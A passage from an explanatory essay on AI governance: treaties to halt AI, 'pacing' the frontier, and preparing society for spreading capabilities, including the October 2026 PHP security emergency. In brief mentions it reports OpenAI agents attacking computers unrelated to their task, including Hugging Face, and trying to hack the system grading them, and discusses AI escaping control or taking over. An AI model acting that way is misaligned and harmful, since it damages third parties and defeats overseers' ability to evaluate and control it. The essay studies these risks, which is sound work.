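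The permission to run existing models depends on a judgement from August 2025, when those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Models have improved a lot since then. If a current model could do much of an AI researcher's work, governments would have to monitor its use as well as the training of its successors, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring use would be much harder.

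### How the agreement would end

A treaty that lasts until AI is safe needs a way to decide when that is. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Their proposed agreement has no expiry date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it if it pursued artificial superintelligence.

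Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before then.

Finke distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the compute limit when met, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. A good condition should track the real danger, leave countries some freedom, be easy to check and have a precedent, in roughly that order of importance. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to check, but it can run out while the danger remains, and companies could spend the last part of it preparing to speed up AI development once it expires. Progress in safety research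 and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but measuring it is an open problem. A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted to prolong the treaty could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need to respond in time if an outsider started building one.

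These designs favour different parties in a dispute. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's, a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition and wait. That makes Finke's agreement easier to sign but less likely to last.

Small actors could cause either an arms control treaty or an AI agreement to collapse. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. He said it hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states, who were not parties to it. Finke includes a withdrawal clause in an AI agreement largely because a state outside it might reach the frontier, and would leave the clause out if no such state existed.

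### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, asks what could make such an agreement impossible by the time governments want one. He identifies fifteen ways this could happen, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Existing chips spread too widely to track; so does chip production | |
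| Training thresholds | | Training works across scattered clusters; research limits fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of punishment aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

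Three of the four reversible pathways are political. A government can change its mind about inspections after one election, but nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait for a frightening accident and then act on the public alarm, because the chips, methods and models might already have spread by the time the politics changed. The pathways also make one another worse. For example, a hidden stock of chips that is harmless today becomes more useful to a covert project as algorithms improve.

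Barnett suggests measures that governments could take now without limiting AI development. They could locate existing AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They could keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspections. They could also fund ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, and require developers to report new capabilities and serious incidents. The United States and China could tell each other where their largest data centres are.

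Because no one knows how much spread would be too much, Barnett concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty means it may already be too late to restrain some kinds of dangerous AI. His measures still seem worth taking, because they would be a small burden compared with a halt, and most of them would also help a government that only wanted to slow or steer development. They matter less to a government content with liability law or with companies reporting on themselves.

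This position partly agrees with the inevitability argument. Barnett expects that, if nothing changes, chips will keep spreading and methods will keep improving, possibly until governments can no longer restrain AI. He therefore wants governments to act while they still can.

### Power, lost benefits and political will

A system for tracking chips, inspecting training and interviewing researchers could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest limiting the scope of the new powers, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent.

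Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but the problem in their draft remains. On the Executive Council, Washington and Beijing alone could agree to amend the treaty for every member. Unless its project was exempt, a university in Brazil would need approval from both countries' inspectors to run 16 H100s for two weeks. Governments that already resent the nuclear powers' privileges may not want to repeat the arrangement. Adding countries to the council would spread power, but each new member would also have a veto.

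The agreement would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and lose America its lead. Grace thinks narrow systems could still do a lot for medicine and longevity, but notes that others disagree.

The case for speed is strongest if advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive, so a ten-year delay would then lead to as many expected deaths as a 7 percent chance of killing everyone. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be justified only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 7 percentage points, and a thirty-year halt would have to cut it by about 20. Real benefits would arrive more slowly and save fewer people, so the required reduction is smaller, and counting future generations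 makes it much smaller still. Even so, someone who puts the whole risk at 5 percent and cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably support a short pause and oppose one that lasts decades.

Political will is the most obvious obstacle. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development. They outline a gradual path that starts with joint declarations, then moves to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later to limits and inspections.

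The US and Chinese governments have since taken a few early steps. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also planned talks that the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue."

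In Shenzhen that November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. None of these reports describes a limit on training or a right to inspect a data centre.

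The talks weaken the claim that the rival power will never discuss restraint. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. One side still has to make the offer, and the other has to believe it. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. These limits make the most powerful chips easier to track by keeping them in fewer places. They may also push China to build more chip factories and make its leaders less willing to let American inspectors in.

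## The case for slowing the leading companies first

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company that makes the Claude models. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants his own industry to slow down. He argued for slowing down in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

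*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without halting development. A country could go faster when its safeguards were good and slower when they weren't. The idea is popular in Washington and San Francisco, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

Like the founders of Mechanize, Amodei expects others to continue if careful developers stop, and he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the danger of AI depends heavily on how companies build it, which gives the leading companies a reason to take more care. He also wants the benefits soon; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

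When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Two things changed his mind in 2026. AI began to do much more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress sped up sharply. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. One victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

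### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which can happen in any order. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety promises, report incidents and inspect training as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its own controls on chip exports.

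The November essay proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators have employee-like access.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
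5. Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it would mainly set minimum standards, so American states could go further in most areas. The law would deliberately exempt small developers, which makes sense only if they are too far behind to matter yet.

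Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow. Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Parekh adds that it is holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company could reverse them.

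The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei would impose on everyone. A company acting alone has good reason to keep its wait short.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leading company stops improving its models for twelve months while a rival three months behind carries on. After three months the rival catches up, and from then on its models are the frontier. At the end of the year, the frontier is only three months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the former leader is nine months behind the rival.

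More generally, if a group of developers stops for *T* months and the closest developer outside the group is *g* months behind, the frontier is delayed by *T* or *g* months, whichever is smaller. Slowing down gives the same total delay as stopping. If the group works at half speed, a three-month lead lasts six months, but when the rival catches up, the frontier is still only three months behind where it would have been.

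A larger coalition helps because it makes the closest outsider more distant. By Amodei's account, which Parekh summarises, the gap between American frontier companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Scher and colleagues guessed that the next developer after those two countries was a couple of years back. With those figures, and three months for the gap between American companies, the sums are:

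| Who stops | Closest developer still going | Delay from a 12-month stop | Delay from a 36-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company, 3 months behind | 3 months | 3 months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company, 6 to 12 months behind | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | Someone else, about 24 months behind | 12 months | About 24 months |

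The second row is probably generous, because Amodei was describing the usual maximum of the American lead. By his own figures, the United States acting without China could barely get the low end of the "year or two" he hopes for. Small outsiders set the limit only in the last row.

The delay is longer if the rival depends on the leader's work. Companies can *distil* a better model by training their own models on its outputs, and they can steal weights or research secrets. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, therefore expect a slowdown in America to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Suppose the rival in the first example catches up at its usual speed, then advances half as fast because it has nothing left to copy. It makes four and a half months of progress in the remaining nine months, so the frontier is seven and a half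 months late instead of three. A rival that could only copy would never pass the leader, and the delay would be the full twelve months.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America can safely lose some of its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company may have 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, an American company that had fallen three months behind could catch up in a little over three months. But an advantage that large should add many months to the American lead every year, yet Amodei's figures suggest the lead has stayed short. Copying may explain why. Parrack accepts that a lead is useless if another country can steal it overnight, and counts time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

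Pacing might also slow a company less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that avoided such setbacks by going more steadily might lose little time.

### September to November 2026

The events of that autumn tested whether the larger coalition could form. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories said that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

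Public support from rival companies was the easy part. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had supported it, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

Governments were harder to persuade. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Parekh says Washington called the idea a hoax. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, refused to protect the companies from antitrust law. China called the plan a "Cold War tactic."

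The Chinese response suggests a conflict in Amodei's plan. A longer delay requires either keeping China further behind or persuading it to slow down as well. Export controls help with the first but make the second harder.

Antitrust law was an obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. A joint slowdown can look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

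*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI might well go on to discuss prices or customers. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same speed limit don't have to make an agreement with one another.

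On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed something milder, a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

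Amodei welcomed the accord for recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed, summarizing its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits would help the government check compliance with a speed limit if it set one, but they don't limit speed by themselves.

The main obstacles to a slowdown in these months all came from large actors. The American government wouldn't support a slowdown, China distrusted the idea, and the biggest companies couldn't safely make a deal without legal protection. The subscribers who sued were small actors, but they were customers, and their power came from American law. No small, permissive country or hidden laboratory blocked a slowdown. This doesn't prove small developers are harmless, because they would become the main obstacle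 only after both great powers had slowed down.

### Whether companies can police themselves

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leading company might like a rule that keeps all the companies in their current order. In a summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The company went ahead with the sale in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.

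Karpf's more specific criticism is that the embedded evaluators, whom a company invites in, lack the power behind bank supervisors. Supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them.

The criticism is strongest against the September version and what Anthropic does voluntarily. Under the November outline, the government could block a model's release or even its training, which is a serious penalty. Amodei's interests still matter, because he could favour rules that suit Anthropic, but legislators can judge a proposed rule without trusting the person who suggested it. They have more reason to be suspicious when a company asks to supervise itself.

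Others think Anthropic's leaders should have done far more to change the situation they complain about. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because you would build it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Calling for legislation is a start, though Anthropic is still training the next model.

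### Whether pacing is too weak

Several critics estimated how much delay the November proposals would produce. Their estimates aren't independent, because they come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay AI that can do AI research without people. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used one of the group's models to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, examined a stronger measure, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable.

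| Measure | What it delays | Median or rough delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
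| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods achieve so little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Postponing one pretraining run does even less, since all the other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model used to estimate these delays somewhat underestimates this one. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. That may be true for a company's place in the race, but it is little evidence of when dangerous AI will arrive.

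These figures are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for a 60-day wait to gain a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested tougher rules that auditors could check. For example, Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for anything else. Another option is to require that any model companies use for AI research finished training at least nine months earlier. They would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company at that limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

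Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the leading companies could provide a useful part of that time by slowing down. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume its research, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

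Another problem with relying on a lead is that somebody has to build it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sees little practical difference between this plan and an openly nationalist one, because in both, the people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate.

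Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to outrun less careful developers, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the field. A company that pulls three months ahead of its rivals brings the frontier forward by three months. If it then waits until they catch up, the frontier only returns to where they would have put it anyway. The company's researchers get a few months to study a more powerful model before anyone else has one, which could be valuable. But the public gets no more time than if the company had never pulled ahead, and it gets less if rivals have copied the company's methods in the meantime.

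Some critics want companies to stop on their own and warn the world. Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly won't save anybody. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, with a 14-day wait for each. Even if nothing happened during those waits, they would add up to only 84 days.

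Stopping alone runs into the same limit, since a rival three months behind soon replaces the company that stopped. Supporters of stopping alone are counting on it to change what governments and rivals do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests a version that would set the company back less if they didn't respond. The company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. A two-month trial would shorten its lead by at most two months. It would also be simpler than promising to pause only if others do, which would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

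## The case for preparing for AI that spreads

Slowing frontier development delays dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't stop them from spreading beyond the companies that reach them first. Better algorithms keep lowering the cost of matching last year's frontier model, so an unregulated developer will eventually be able to afford it. Some people who accept this forecast conclude that governments should use the time before then to make society less vulnerable.

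Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls that interval an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier to its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences.

### Why restrictions wear out

Toner was answering people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks this confuses two aims. A government can watch the most capable systems in existence by looking for the largest clusters, which grow more expensive every year. But to stop anyone from using AI to engineer smallpox in a garage, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper every year. Toner says a task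 that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Nuclear weapons are the usual model for such restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, yet the number of bombs they missed would still grow.

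Toner supports limited restrictions because they lengthen the buffer. For example, she values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expected that restricting access to some capabilities would become increasingly necessary. Better forecasts of capabilities would also lengthen the buffer by letting preparation start earlier.

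The time gained from the two methods adds up. Suppose defences take *D* months to build, forecasters give *F* months' warning before a capability appears, and it then takes *L* months to spread. Defenders are ready in time if *D* is no more than *F* + *L*. If water companies need 24 months to replace old software and the capability spreads in 12, they will be exposed for a year unless they were warned a year before it appeared. A month of warning helps defenders as much as a month of secrecy, and it restricts nobody. When OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

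### What defenders would build

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had made a broader argument the year before. They see adaptation as a complement to changing what models can do, and they sort adaptive measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, those might mean prosecuting people who sell attack tools, fixing the hospital's software, and keeping paper records so that surgeons can go on working. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, which is broader than having a plan for each predicted danger and matters because forecasters will miss some.

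Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more interested in which technologies people develop first. Since 2023 he has argued for speeding up those that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He also prefers defences that don't put one government or company in charge. Even if people eventually obtain every important capability, as Bostrom conjectured, they may still be able to get the protective ones before the dangerous ones.

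AI can be one of the defenses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like on a system, so they can spot an attack and contain it before anyone notices. But much of the work Toner has in mind, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack, needs no AI.

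In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the models' capabilities. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore these bottlenecks, so the critics concentrate on slowing capabilities. Other people, they say, see the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed, and so resist even improvements such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions instead. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely only on alignment and restrictions on access.

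Organisations are slow to adopt new technology, which makes some harms less worrying but also makes defence harder. A hospital may need a budget, a contract and a committee to install better software, while a criminal can start using a better model without any of them.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs some 70 percent of websites. The finding and fixing of two critical flaws in it show how a buffer works in practice and how easily people can waste one.

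The weakness existed before the AI that exposed it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs in 2024, but nobody knew how to turn them into an attack. Every possible repair had drawbacks, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called this delay a structural failure.

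By 2026, AI had become good at finding and exploiting such flaws, and defenders had early access to some of the best tools. On July 30, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, on August 11, it reported a way for an outsider to take over a server. The same day, OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem, which PHP's developers had been unable to pin down since 2024.

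The repair took 71 days, even though it was now the Foundation's top priority. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, which was due on October 22. This would protect many sites without tipping off attackers.

The flaws did not stay secret until the fixes were due. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On October 20 the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online, and the developers released the fixes the next day, a day ahead of schedule. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reported that governments across Europe were taking servers offline. Irei's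 *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounted that warnings filled the headlines and social media and organisations around the world scrambled to respond. InfoQ found that many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all.

Attackers tried hard to catch up. By October 26 a Dutch laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. But the only confirmed successes were against decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built an attack that worked on ordinary servers, and it kept the method private. If so, defenders were still ahead in developing a reliable attack, which mattered most.

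On October 28, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed about 209,000 attempts on the security firm's own sensors and two successes. A day later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) put GreyNoise's count of successes at six or more. It also reported a claim by another firm, Dream, that a Chinese group had combined the PHP flaws with another flaw to break into servers affiliated with the American government.

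The mass break-ins that many experts expected had not happened by October 30, when Whittaker reviewed the situation, but many servers were still unpatched. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers fixed seven more critical flaws on November 19, including one left over from an incomplete repair in October. On December 3, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

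Whittaker credits the outcome partly to coordination and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Nobody can test how much each contributed, because that would mean repeating October without the early warning. The dates show that finding the problem took less time than fixing it. Defenders had 67 days between Calif's report and the first known attack, and they needed 71. They would have had about two years if they had settled on a repair when the first signs appeared.

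Those 67 days were also part of a longer buffer, the time before attackers can easily find flaws for themselves. Keeping a single flaw secret helps only during that time. Once anyone can run a model that does what Calif did, attackers will be able to search all the old software that nobody has checked, so defenders need to fix as many flaws as they can before then. They may not have long. On December 4, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported that American officials believed intruders had used an AI-powered framework against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

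### Where defence may not keep up

Software favors the defender. Developers can attack their own programs as often as they like and copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. An operator who can't patch a server in time can unplug it, as several governments did.

Biological defence is much harder, because somebody has to design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. Failure can also do far more harm. One successful attack on a website may disrupt its owner's work for a week, but one successful attack with a contagious disease could kill millions. If a defence stops 95 percent of attacks and ten people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse.

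Toner's suggestions include broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, better disease monitoring and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The first three would be worth having anyway, because natural pandemics happen. Screening may be the best hope of stopping an attack before it starts, since an attacker still needs physical materials no matter how good the model is. But screening has its own "someone else" problem, because one supplier that doesn't check its customers could undo much of the work of those that do.

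Adaptation helps least against AI that escapes human control. The buffer depends on a new capability being in fairly safe hands at first and becoming dangerous as it spreads. A system that its own developer can't control may be dangerous from the first day, inside a frontier company. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, has published a similar criticism of rules that apply only when a model is released, because some of the most serious risks might come from companies' internal use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also belonged to a leading company.

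Toner excludes takeover by AI from her argument for this reason. People have long experience of technologies that give criminals more power, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Some preparation would still help. Secure computers are harder for any intruder to break into, human or not, and people could notice and reverse a gradual handover of decisions to machines. But a government that worries mainly about losing control of AI can't rely on a buffer.

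The strategy for ordinary misuse could also fail if threats emerge too quickly. Toner says she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval.

### Who pays

Nearly everyone who uses the web benefits from secure PHP, but hardly anyone has to pay for it. A small group of volunteers and contractors looks after its security. Daubois (2026) described this arrangement in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* a week before the emergency, and asked businesses for sponsorship. A grant paid for the Foundation's newer security team. Barron (2026) announced in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the grant would also pay for one more developer, Scherzer, to work for a short time on improvements other than fixing security flaws. Six weeks later, he was publishing the emergency fixes at 6:30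 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

AI has made this work more productive but has also added to it. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision.

Public goods often have this problem, and the usual answer is for governments to pay or to make the companies that profit pay. A German public agency, the Sovereign Tech Agency, funded the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of the flaw. AI companies are another obvious source of money, since their models make old weaknesses more dangerous. Some already donate tools and audits, but those mostly help to find flaws. The PHP developers didn't have enough people to fix them, nor did many website operators have enough to install the fixes.

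A lack of money also limits how far resilience can replace rules. A rich country can protect its own hospitals and still depend on software that volunteers maintain, or face an outbreak that started in a country with no disease monitoring.

### How slower leaders can help defenders

Resilience and slowing AI can each make the other more useful, though people often present them as alternatives. Suppose a new dangerous capability spreads every four months, and a national team needs nine months to prepare for each one. The team's backlog grows without limit. Halving the pace of AI gives the team eight months, which still isn't enough. Adding staff to cut preparation to six months isn't enough at the original pace either. With both changes, the team finishes preparing for each capability with two months to spare.

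Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, though they don't want to preserve the status quo for its own sake. Buterin went further in 2025, suggesting that governments might develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, so that people could prepare.

Slowing training and delaying release have different effects. Suppose a leading company would reach a capability in January, and an independent rival would reach it and publish the weights a year later. If the leader delays its training until July and the rival doesn't slow down, the buffer between them shrinks from twelve months to six. A better defence against misuse is for the leader to train the model on time, give it to defenders and delay the general release. But delaying release doesn't protect against a model that its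 developer can't control. Only slower training gives researchers more time before that danger exists. A government worried about both misuse and loss of control would have to slow the rival as well, or accept a shorter buffer in exchange for safer training.

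## What other restricted technologies show

A slowdown or a treaty would require governments to hold back a useful technology, and even people who would rather prepare for AI's spread want some time to prepare. Governments have tried to restrain other useful technologies, with results ranging from near-complete success to near-complete failure.

### Nuclear weapons

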